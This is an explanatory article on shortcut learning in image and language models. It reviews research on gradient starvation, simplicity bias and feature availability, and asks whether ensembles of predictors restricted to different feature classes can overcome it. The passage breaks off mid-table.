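# Combining predictors trained on different classes of features to overcome shortcut learning

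## What is shortcut learning, and how might several predictors overcome it?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not where people later use the model. Many remedies change how a single model learns. Another proposal is to train several models, restrict each to a different class of features, and combine their outputs.

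### Cows on grass, camels on sand

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed set. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a classifier labels photographs "cow" or "camel". People mostly photograph cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so the classifier can do well on such pictures by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then labels a cow on a sandy beach "camel".

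A feature is any property computed from the input that carries some information about the label. The photographs offer plenty: the animal's outline, the texture of its coat, the colour of the ground. Nobody writes these into a modern neural network by hand. Training compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and adjusts its parameters, over and over, to lower the average error. For n photographs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the quantity to reduce is

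(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the classifier and ℓ, the loss, is a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. Nothing in the formula refers to animals. A rule about grass is worth exactly as much as the errors it removes, and so is a rule about humps.

Suppose there are 500 training photographs of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of each animal on its usual ground. That gives 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. A rule that uses only the ground gets 950 right. Suppose a rule that uses only the outline gets 90% right in each of the four groups, failing when an animal is half hidden by a bush or faces the camera. The ground rule has the lower average error, so training would select it if it could use only one rule. A network can use both features, but training tends to settle on the simplest feature that works (simplicity bias),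 and once that feature classifies most examples correctly, little training signal remains for the others (gradient starvation).

The usual check on a classifier does not detect this. Developers set aside some photographs at random before training and measure accuracy on those. These photographs have the same mix of cows on grass and camels on sand, so classifying by the ground is about 95% accurate on them too.

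*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate the two: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A small network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between object and location, because it had learned location. More testing on pictures with the original arrangement could not have shown which rule the network had learned, since all three rules give the same answers on them.

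Shifted data, which is test data from a different distribution than the training data, does separate them. For the cow classifier, this could be photographs taken on beaches.

### How large the damage can be

The cow and camel network is imaginary, but a real system has also failed to recognize a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a few photographs to a commercial image-tagging service. It tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. It tagged another cow by the sea as "mammal".

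The same researchers also measured error rates, which are stronger evidence than three photographs. They trained a network to recognise animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It was wrong on 19% of test pictures from the locations in its training data and on 41% of those from new locations, although the region was the same and the mix of species was similar.

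Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure when the cases where the shortcut misleads are rare. The ground rule above is 95% accurate overall but gets every cow on sand wrong. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, usually the one where the shortcut misleads. The ground rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and the outline rule 90%, even though the outline rule is less accurate overall. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the corresponding training objectives. The ordinary objective is the average loss over all examples, and the worst-group objective is the largest of the groups' average losses. The survey also lists some of the names researchers have used for the problem, including dataset bias, group robustness and spurious correlation.

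In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset similar to the cows and camels example. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. On test pictures, a standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% on the worst group, meaning the worst combination of bird and background. On the training pictures it was perfect in every group. It had presumably memorised the exceptions, which would not help it classify a new picture of a waterbird on land.

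These were single-purpose image networks of the late 2010s. In 2025, related failures appeared in vision-language models, which are trained on very large, varied collections and answer free-form questions about pictures. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, kept the pictures, and swapped in objects at odds with the scene. For instance, a question about a baseball bat on a baseball field might become one about a vehicle that was also there. GPT-5's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, fell from 100 to about 61, where coin-flipping would give about 50. Some of that fall may be unrelated to context, since a distant vehicle can be harder to see than a bat. But poor visibility can't explain wrong answers to the questions where the object was plausible but absent.

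In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 errors that GPT-4o had made on existing tests and that they could trace to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day when the question is about the weather. They then generated new pictures containing each cue. Fifteen models answered between 23% and 51% of the questions about these pictures correctly, against 64% to 85% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Guessing would have given 41%. Because the researchers chose cues that had already misled GPT-4o, the results don't measure how often such cues appear in ordinary use. They do show that training on large and varied data had not stopped models from relying on them.

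### When is the background a shortcut?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is used. A core feature predicts the label in both. Because these definitions depend on the conditions of use, the same feature in the same network can be a shortcut for one user and a core feature for another.

Suppose a farm keeps its cows on grass and its camels in a sand paddock, and a neural network counts them using fixed cameras. The ground is then a legitimate cue for telling them apart, and perhaps the best one at dusk, when outlines blur. If the same network is used in an app for holiday photographs, the ground becomes a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a similar medical case. A model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that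 hospital's rate of pneumonia in its predictions. The hospital was an informative cue for the hospitals the model was trained on, but the model did badly at new ones.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes the dependence explicit by using one probability distribution for training and another for deployment. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides during training, but not during deployment. This definition is slightly too narrow to cover the cow example. If the outline identified the animal perfectly, the ground would add nothing even in training, so the definition would not count it as spurious. A network could still rely on the ground and fail on the beach.

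Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, distinguish three other definitions of a shortcut: a feature that fails on shifted data, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. Their own definition compares two features using pairs of inputs on which the features conflict. For example, if a network gives different labels to a cow on grass and a cow on sand, but the same label to a cow and a camel that both stand on grass, then ground is a shortcut relative to outline.

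The causal definition rightly excludes grass as a feature for recognising cows, since grass does not make an animal a cow, but it also excludes some reliable predictors. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the brightness of the night sky, which predicts the tides without causing them because the moon drives both. A forecaster could use that link for years. Of the 287 papers they examined, only 12 defined spuriousness causally, while 126 asked whether a correlation generalises to unseen data. Bell and Wang complain that such papers rarely specify *which* unseen data. This criticism seems right, because someone can invent conditions in which any given feature fails, so requiring features to work everywhere would make all of them shortcuts.

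We therefore cannot tell from the training photographs alone which of their regularities will last, so we need outside information. Arjovsky and colleagues look for it in differences between sources of data. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is at least unstable. Combining specialised predictors relies instead on some idea of what kinds of feature there are.

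### Dividing the evidence

The proposal has three steps.

1. Separate the features into classes, each a group of features of one kind, such as shape, texture or background.
2. Train one predictor on each class, without access to the others.
3. Combine their outputs into one prediction.

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs are merged in this way. For the cow on the beach, the ensemble might have one predictor for outline, one for coat texture and one for ground. The ground predictor outputs "camel", as the single network did. If the other two output "cow", a majority vote gives the right answer. The outline predictor had to learn outlines because it could not rely on grass.

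Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, come closest to stating the idea in this form. They made shape predictors by running an edge detector over each image, which removes most of the texture. They made texture predictors by using a network that processes only small patches, so it cannot use the object's overall shape. They describe such restrictions as different perspectives on the same data.

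Any gain from combining models depends on their error overlap, which is how much more often they are wrong on the same inputs than would be expected from their accuracies alone. If two models are each wrong on 10% of photographs, both will be wrong on about 1% if their errors are unrelated, but on 10% if they always fail together, in which case voting can't correct any errors.

The proposal differs in this way from an ordinary ensemble, which usually trains the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Every network in such an ensemble can use the ground, so five of them may well all vote "camel", and their agreement could be mistaken for confidence.

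The name makes mixture-of-experts layers, which are common in large language models, easy to confuse with the proposal. In such a layer, a small routing component sends each input, or each piece of an input, to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The whole network trains together on a single objective. The layer divides inputs among the experts without separating their features, so an expert that receives the beach photograph gets both the sand and the cow.

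Three assumptions hold the proposal up, and each can fail.

This approach requires someone to be able to separate the classes of features. An edge detector applied to the beach photograph keeps the outline of the cow, but also the line of the surf and perhaps the ripples in the sand, so a "shape" predictor may still have access to the background. Cropping the picture to the animal is only a partial solution, because the crop keeps some of the ground and all of the light that falls on the animal. When Beery and colleagues cropped their wildlife pictures this way, errors fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations.

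At least one predictor must capture core features. Training predictors on different classes of features guarantees only that they differ. For example, if the photographer took the cows in the morning and the camels at noon, a predictor restricted to coat colour could learn the light instead of the coat. Two of the ensemble's three predictors would then rely on shortcuts.

The combining rule must also avoid favouring the shortcut. The ground predictor is the most accurate of the three on the training photographs, so a rule that weights predictors in proportion to their training accuracy would give the most weight to the one that fails on beach photographs.

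## Why does one network ignore features that would help it?

A network trained on the cow and camel photographs may ignore useful features for several reasons, and which reasons apply affects whether more data, a larger network or separate training would help.

### How an easy feature uses up the training signal

Take a classifier with two labels, coded y = +1 for cow and y = −1 for camel, whose output f(x) is positive when it answers "cow". The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. The usual loss for such a classifier is the logistic loss, a form of cross-entropy:

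ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Training changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss. Differentiating gives

dℓ/dm = −1/(1 + e^m) = −σ(−m),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. By the chain rule, the factor σ(−m) multiplies a photograph's contribution to every parameter's update, whichever feature the parameter serves. It is in effect the amount of training signal that the photograph still supplies.

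| Margin m | Probability given to the right label | Signal σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |

Suppose the network has learned to use the grass, and the grass alone gives a photograph a margin of 5. The photograph's training signal for the outline is now about a seventy-fifth of what it was at the start. The outline is as informative as before, but learning it would barely reduce the loss.

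A model with two weights shows the consequence. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ = 3y stands for the ground and x₂ = y for the outline. Either feature is enough to identify the animal perfectly in training, but the ground has three times the amplitude, perhaps because it covers more of the picture. If both weights start at zero, their updates are always in the ratio 3 to 1, so w₁ = 3w₂ and the margin is 3w₁ + w₂ = 10w₂. At a margin of 5, the outline's weight is only 0.5. For a cow on sand, the ground changes sign and the output is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, so the model confidently predicts "camel". If we train the same model without x₁, the outline's weight must reach 5 to give the same margin, and the model labels the cow on sand correctly.

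The earlier example of 1,000 photographs was less extreme, because the ground was wrong for 50 of them. A classifier that uses only the ground does best with a confidence of 95%, which is a margin of about 2.9 on the 950 ordinary photographs and −2.9 on the 50 exceptions. Each ordinary photograph then supplies a signal of 0.05 and each exception 0.95. The total is 95, compared with 500 at the start of training, so about a fifth of the signal remains for learning the outline. Half of that remainder comes from the 50 exceptions, and it disappears too if a large network memorises them one by one, as the Waterbirds network apparently did with its exceptions.

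Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. In their analysis, the most frequent features in a dataset held back others that were rarer but equally informative. Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, had already made a related argument in terms of information. They measure the signal for a further feature by how much it reduces the remaining uncertainty about the label:

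signal(f_k) = I(Y; f_k | f₁, …, f_(k−1)),

where Y is the label and f₁ to f_(k−1) are the features already learned. Summed over all features, these signals cannot exceed the uncertainty in the label itself. For two equally common animals that is one bit, however many photographs there are. In the cow example, the outline on its own carries 0.53 bits about the label. To a classifier that already uses the ground it adds only 0.12.

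To test the idea, Song and colleagues put two handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to name the one on the left. They varied how legible the left digit was and how often the digit on the right matched it. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify the digit on the right from the network's learned features. The calculated signal had a correlation of 0.92 with that accuracy.

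*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the claim. It defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper shows that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples and the network minimises cross-entropy. The proof assumes two labels and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters, so evidence about ordinary networks has to come from experiments.

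In one experiment, a small network learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. When they were just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, it learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored the vertical axis. Longer training and the usual regularisation methods made no difference.

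The larger experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a classifier must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The digit's colour matched the label in 80% of the training pictures from one source and 90% from another, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier using shape alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. A standard network scored 23.7% on the test pictures, while a network trained on greyscale copies scored 73.0%.

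The greyscale result is encouraging for separate training, but the standard network's failure is weak evidence of starvation. Colour was the better predictor in training, so even an ideal classifier would have followed it wherever colour and shape conflicted. Pezeshki and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps margins small and so stops the training signal from dying away. Tests on coloured pictures without digits showed that the network still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes and scored 68.4%. They set the size of the penalty with access to the test condition, which inflates that score.

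Starvation can also be useful. If the easy feature still predicts the label in deployment, a network that stops learning once it has learned that feature is less likely to fit noise in weaker features.

### Networks that read only the digit

Gradient starvation explains why the second feature gets little signal, but not which feature the network learns first. One answer is simplicity bias, in which training finds the simplest predictive feature. However, it is difficult to define "simple" without looking at what the network learned.

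Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoided the circularity by building datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. They defined a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the labels using that feature alone. One feature might be positive for one label and negative for the other, so a single straight cut separates them. Another might alternate between the labels in five or seven bands ("slabs"), which takes four or six cuts.

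They made an image version by stacking two pictures, with a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image with the first label had a zero above a car, and every image with the second had a one above a truck. Either half was therefore enough to determine the label, but cars and trucks are much harder to tell apart than zeros and ones.

To find out which half of a picture a trained network used, researchers replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of a randomly chosen one, which broke its link to the label. They then measured how well the network's outputs still ranked one label above the other, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Four standard image networks still scored 1.00 when the photographs at the bottom were randomized, but only 0.50 to 0.52 when the digits at the top were. So the networks had ignored the cars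 and trucks in the photographs. They could have learned to tell them apart, since one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

The bias can lower accuracy even on ordinary test data, with no distribution shift. In the earlier experiment, the digit was a perfect predictor, so using the photograph could not have improved training accuracy. But the researchers also built artificial data in which the simple feature gave only 95% accuracy, while each of 49 seven-slab features gave 100%. Networks trained on the slabs alone reached about 100%. When the simple feature was present, networks used only that feature and stayed at about 95%, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

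Larger networks did not help, and even one with 2,000 hidden units used one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, made networks more robust. In the artificial data, however, the more robust networks used several simple features and still ignored all the complex ones. These experiments show how strong the bias can be, but they don't establish its usual strength, because they used features constructed to differ widely in difficulty and natural photographs rarely divide so cleanly into simple and complex features.

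Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more general definition of simplicity, based on the length of a description. Imagine having to send someone the labels of N photographs in as few bits as possible. You can send a rule first and then correct its errors. The total cost is

L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule p and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per photograph that its imperfect predictions cost. A short rule wins when N is small, because a longer one has to save enough on corrections to pay for its own length. If a rule about outlines takes 2,000 bits more to describe than a rule about grass and saves 0.1 bits per photograph, it becomes worthwhile beyond 20,000 photographs.

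On this account, more data can move a network from a shortcut to a core feature, provided that the core feature is the better predictor in training. More data can also do harm when a complicated cue that identifies the source of each picture slightly improves predictions. With a large enough dataset, that improvement will outweigh the cue's complexity, and the network will learn the cue and fail on pictures from new sources. Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured digits that also carried small watermarks, and the networks switched features as the theory predicts.

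The 95% experiment fits this theory less well. The seven-slab rule would have saved roughly 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples and takes only a few dozen numbers to write down, so an ideal compressor would have switched to it. Marty and colleagues allow a rule's length to depend on the learning method, and a slab rule may be very long for a network trained by gradient descent. That lets the theory account for the result, but it means we have to measure what is simple for a given kind of network because we can't tell from the feature alone.

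The simple feature is sometimes the right one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examined CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with captions. After further training on specific tasks, the models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on data that differed from the training data, while more complex models better resisted deliberate attacks. A bias towards simple features helps when the core feature is simpler than the shortcut and hurts when it is more complex.

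### Predictivity and availability

Some reliance on a shortcut is statistically justified. In the earlier example of a cow on sand, the ground is right 95% of the time and the outline 90%. The ground gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of "camel" and the outline gives 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 19 to 9. An ideal classifier trained on those photographs would answer "camel" too, though with only 68% confidence. To find out whether networks have a bias of their own, we need to compare them with such a classifier.

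*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measures how much more a trained network relies on a shortcut than the best possible classifier does. It separates a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the right label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the paper's artificial data, two hidden numbers stood for a shortcut and a core feature. Each number moved the input along its own direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the researchers made a feature more available by making its number move the input farther.

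When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough stretching, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The bias grew with the number of layers. It also appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label. A standard image network favoured the larger object, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. This may partly explain why backgrounds so often become shortcuts, since they usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does.

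Networks without nonlinear units showed little of this bias, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In a linear model, doubling the size of a feature and halving its weight leaves the output unchanged. When the features are noisy, the loss has one best solution, and a linear model can reach it however large each feature is. (The two-weight model above behaved differently because both of its features were perfect. No finite weights are best in that case, and the larger feature gains the larger share.)

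Hermann and colleagues also give a proof for very wide two-layer networks. A linear network learns a function with a single component, so changing a feature's availability can only scale the whole prediction up or down. A network of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs, learns a function with two components, and changing availability alters the mix between them. When features are equally predictive, the resulting bias always favours the more available one. The proof uses an approximation of ReLUs, and the bias appears only in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure, so the proof establishes the direction of the effect better than its size.

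They found the same pattern with natural images. On a version of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, making the background more predictive changed the network's answers far more than it would change an ideal classifier's. They also shrank the background or removed its colour, which made it less available without changing how well it predicted the label. Accuracy then rose on the pictures where bird and background conflicted.

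### What remains of the unused features

A network may compute a feature without using it to make predictions. In that case, the feature might be recoverable without training a new network. Researchers check whether a feature is present with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity while the network stays fixed.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed image networks before and after training on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. Before training, all three properties could be partly read from the network, with colour the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented mainly colour. When shape and texture both did, it represented mainly shape. In each case the network favoured the feature that was easier to read before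 training, so probing an untrained network offers a way to guess which feature will become a shortcut without training it first.

Training also made some features harder to read. In one of the networks, a shape that predicted the label perfectly was less readable in some layers after training than before, because colour predicted the label too. Properties irrelevant to the label also became less readable, but they could usually still be read with above-chance accuracy. Song and colleagues found a similar result for an irrelevant digit in their two-digit experiment. A probe read the right-hand digit with 84% accuracy from an untrained network, and with 68% after the network had learned to name the left-hand one. Accuracy was about 90% for networks trained on the same pictures without labels.

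How much of an unused feature a network retains depends on how hard the feature is. Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on strings of ones and zeros that contained an easy feature and a hard one, which required combining inputs in a way that no single layer can. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it was right 80% of the time and the hard one was right 90% of the time. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. The individual inputs were still readable, but the combination that made them useful was missing. Retraining only the last layer of a network that ignored the hard feature would therefore do little to recover it.

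### Evidence from language models

Most of these experiments are from 2023 or earlier and used networks that are small by current standards. Later work on language models supports their general conclusions, though some of it uses the same terms with different meanings.

There is good evidence that language models learn simple statistics first. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews studies in which a model's early predictions follow overall word frequency, and in which a part of the network that predicts each word from the previous one forms early in training. It also questions whether simplicity is the reason, since simple patterns may just be more common in the data, in which case the bias is towards frequency.

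*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the term gradient starvation to transformers, the networks behind current language models. It approximates the loss near a solution as a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. The update in each direction is proportional to the steepness times the remaining error in that direction. The paper assumes, and supports with measurements, that grammatical patterns lie along steep directions and meaning along shallow ones. If so, early updates mostly improve grammar.

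This mechanism differs from the one in the two-weight model because, in a bowl of this kind, progress in one direction does not reduce the signal in another. Meaning is slow to learn because its own directions are shallow, so removing the grammatical patterns would help only by allowing larger steps. If this is the main reason language models learn meaning slowly, separate training would help them less.

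A similar doubt applies to *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), which argues that frequent, easy words use up the training effort before a model learns the rare words that matter. But every word has its own term in the loss, so once the model gets the easy words right, their gradients shrink and the hard words account for more of the total. Starvation in the original sense requires two features that predict the *same* word. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) is closer to this case. It points out that a model can often predict a piece of text from a memorised phrase, a grammatical template or the topic, and that a low loss suggests the model has found the easiest of these. It proposes training a small model briefly, picking out the examples whose loss stays high, and showing the main model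 more of them.

Experiments from 2026 on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, tested which of two features a classifier would use when either was enough to separate the training data. For example, one classifier was trained to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, then tested on Spanish prose and English code. It sorted the test texts by language. The experiments covered 37 features and 663 pairs, and each feature was given a single number, its feature strength. In pairs that weren't used to estimate these strengths, the classifier used the stronger feature 92% of the time. Both features in a pair predicted the training labels perfectly, so differences in strength reflect something like availability.

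Language and altered spelling were among the strongest features, while whether a passage contained lies was among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn an incidental feature of style instead. A feature's strength also depends on the training method. Linear probes on the same model ranked the features noticeably differently from fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own parameters. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards that feature but had little effect on the probes.

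### Training without the easy feature

If one feature weakens the signal for another, we can restore that signal by removing the first feature. A predictor with no access to the ground starts with every photograph at a margin of 0, and the signal for the outline stays high until the predictor can classify the photograph from the outline. The networks that ignored cars and trucks could learn them once the digits were gone, and the greyscale network learned the shapes that colour had overridden. Neither result required a new kind of network or a new loss.

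The restored signal goes to the easiest feature that remains, which may be another shortcut, such as the colour of the light. Someone who wants a predictor based on outlines may therefore have to remove several easier features first.

The easy feature probably has to be absent throughout training. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified perfectly using complex features and trained it further on data that also contained a simple feature. The network began to rely on the simple feature as well. When they started instead from an even blend of that network and a random one, it came to rely on the simple feature alone. So if someone trains an outline predictor and a ground predictor separately, joins them into one network and then trains the whole network on the original photographs, the outline predictor may lose some of what it learned in separate training.

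## Is it enough to train the same network several times?

Restricting each predictor to a class of features takes work and requires knowing what the classes are. A random-seed ensemble, whose networks differ only in their random seed, needs neither. If one network happened to rely on the ground and another on the outline, they would be specialised without anyone having restricted their features.

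Published results seem to conflict on whether networks that differ only in their seed learn different features. In some experiments, every network learns the same shortcut. In others, the networks learn noticeably different features, and combining them helps most on new kinds of data. The conflict is largely explained by how evenly matched the available features were.

### Ten networks, one shortcut

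Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two artificial datasets. In one, every feature separated the labels in five alternating bands, so all the features were equally simple and predictive. Networks trained with different seeds relied on different features. The training set was deliberately small, so a single network overfitted and scored only about 75% on new examples. Averaging five networks added about 15 points and averaging ten added about 20, although part of that gain came from reducing overfitting.

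The other dataset came from a noisier version of the experiment in which a simple feature was right 95% of the time. The simple feature now gave almost no information about half of the examples, so a classifier using it alone had to guess on that half and could reach only 75% accuracy overall. Each of the other features predicted the label perfectly but needed seven bands to do so. Every network relied on the simple, noisy feature and misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%.

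Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles of ordinary image classifiers may gain accuracy by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, without adding harder ones such as shape.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested how much the seed matters when several features predict the label equally well. Their pictures showed plain figures that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In training, these properties always changed together, so that the first label might, for example, always go with a small red square. The test pictures mixed the properties, so a network's answers showed which one it used.

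Networks of three different designs sorted nearly all the mixed pictures by colour. For two of the designs, accuracy on every other property was 33%, the same as guessing among three labels. The third design, a convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. The researchers repeated the training with ten random starting points, and the order of preference hardly changed.

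To find out why the starting point mattered so little, they took networks that already relied on one property, shifted their parameters by a random amount, and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had used shape, size or orientation relied more on colour the larger the shift. Solutions based on colour therefore seem to occupy far more of the space of possible parameters, so a random starting point will usually lead to one of them.

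Colour was also the simplest property, measured by how many parameters a network needed to learn to label the pictures by it. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. When the researchers left colour out of the set of predictive properties, the networks relied on size instead, a change that training with ten different seeds had not produced.

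The preference was milder on photographs of faces. Networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age, but no property dominated as colour did in the coloured shapes dataset.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a simple shortcut alongside a core feature that depends on a combination of inputs. It proves that when the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, the shortcut competes with the core feature during training and eventually suppresses it. Retraining with another seed would not recover the core feature in this case.

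### Different seeds, different representations

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their argument starts from a definition of what one representation adds to another. A representation Φ is the set of features that a network computes before its last layer. For data from a distribution P, let C*_P(Φ) be the lowest expected loss that any linear classifier can reach using Φ. Adding features cannot raise this number, because the classifier can always give them zero weight:

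C*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) ≤ C*_P(Φ₂).

If the left side is strictly smaller, Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks. If

C*_P(Φ₁) = C*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C*_P(Φ₂),

the two representations carry equivalent information.

Suppose training works perfectly and finds a representation with the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. A run with another seed reaches the same minimum. Joining the two representations cannot lower the loss further, so they carry equivalent information, even if they share no features. The combination therefore does no better than either one alone on new examples from the training distribution.

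This conclusion holds only for P. Suppose that in the training photographs, the animal can be identified perfectly from either its outline or the ground it stands on, and that one network has learned to use the ground and another the outline. On training data, neither network's representation adds anything to the other's. On photographs where the animals stand on random ground, a linear classifier using the first network's representation can only guess, but adding the second network's representation makes it perfect. Two networks can therefore look redundant on ordinary test data and still differ greatly on shifted data.

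To test this, Zhang and Bottou trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They joined the copies' representations end to end, froze them, and trained a linear probe on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | iNaturalist accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.58% | 37.91% |
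| One much wider ResNet-50 | 375 million | 78.46% | 38.71% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained together as one network | 94 million | 75.62% | 41.89% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.15% | 46.55% |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.36% | 49.65% |

The wide network was slightly better than the four separate ones on ImageNet and almost eight points worse on iNaturalist. The most informative comparison is between four networks trained as one and four trained separately, which have the same architecture and give the linear probe the same number of features. The four trained as one beat a single ResNet-50 by 4.0 points, and training them separately added another 4.7, so a little under half of the total gain came with the extra features and the rest depended on separate training.

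A network seems to learn more features during a single training run than it keeps. Zhang and Bottou saved five copies of one network at intervals during a single run with large parameter updates, then used them to learn new categories from a few examples each. The five copies joined together did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best copy alone. Features that no longer reduce the training loss apparently disappear as training continues.

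Some standard training methods speed up the loss of useful features. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks a network's parameters, raised accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when the researchers reused those networks' features for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other categories, accuracy was 29.2% with weight decay and 49.7% without it. Training the joined networks further as a whole also worked poorly, while fine-tuning each network separately and then joining them preserved the advantage of combining them.

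None of this quite answers the question about shortcuts, because the linear probe was trained on labelled iNaturalist pictures and could learn which features worked there. A classifier given its first picture of a cow on a beach has no labelled beach pictures to learn from. The iNaturalist results show that the four networks contained useful features between them, but not that averaging their original outputs would have used those features.

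Zhang and Bottou ran one experiment that is closer to the shortcut problem. They trained networks to detect tumours in labelled medical images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another. A classifier built on a single network averaged 66.6%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points between runs. Combining networks from two seeds raised the average to 74.3%, and combining twenty raised it to 76.5%, with a variation of only half a point. Two rounds of a method that reweights the training examples to bring out further features reached 78.2%. Using more seeds helped considerably, but deliberate diversification did at least as well with much less repeated training.

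### How training can drop a feature it needs

*These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025; revised February 2026) gives a small example in which a network loses a useful feature even though its training data include the task that needs it.

The network can compute only two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and must separate the labels with a straight line. The four possible inputs are the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), labeled +, and (0, 1) and (0, −1), labeled −. The data come from four sources, each containing three of the points.

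| Source | Half of its examples | A quarter of its examples each | Feature that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
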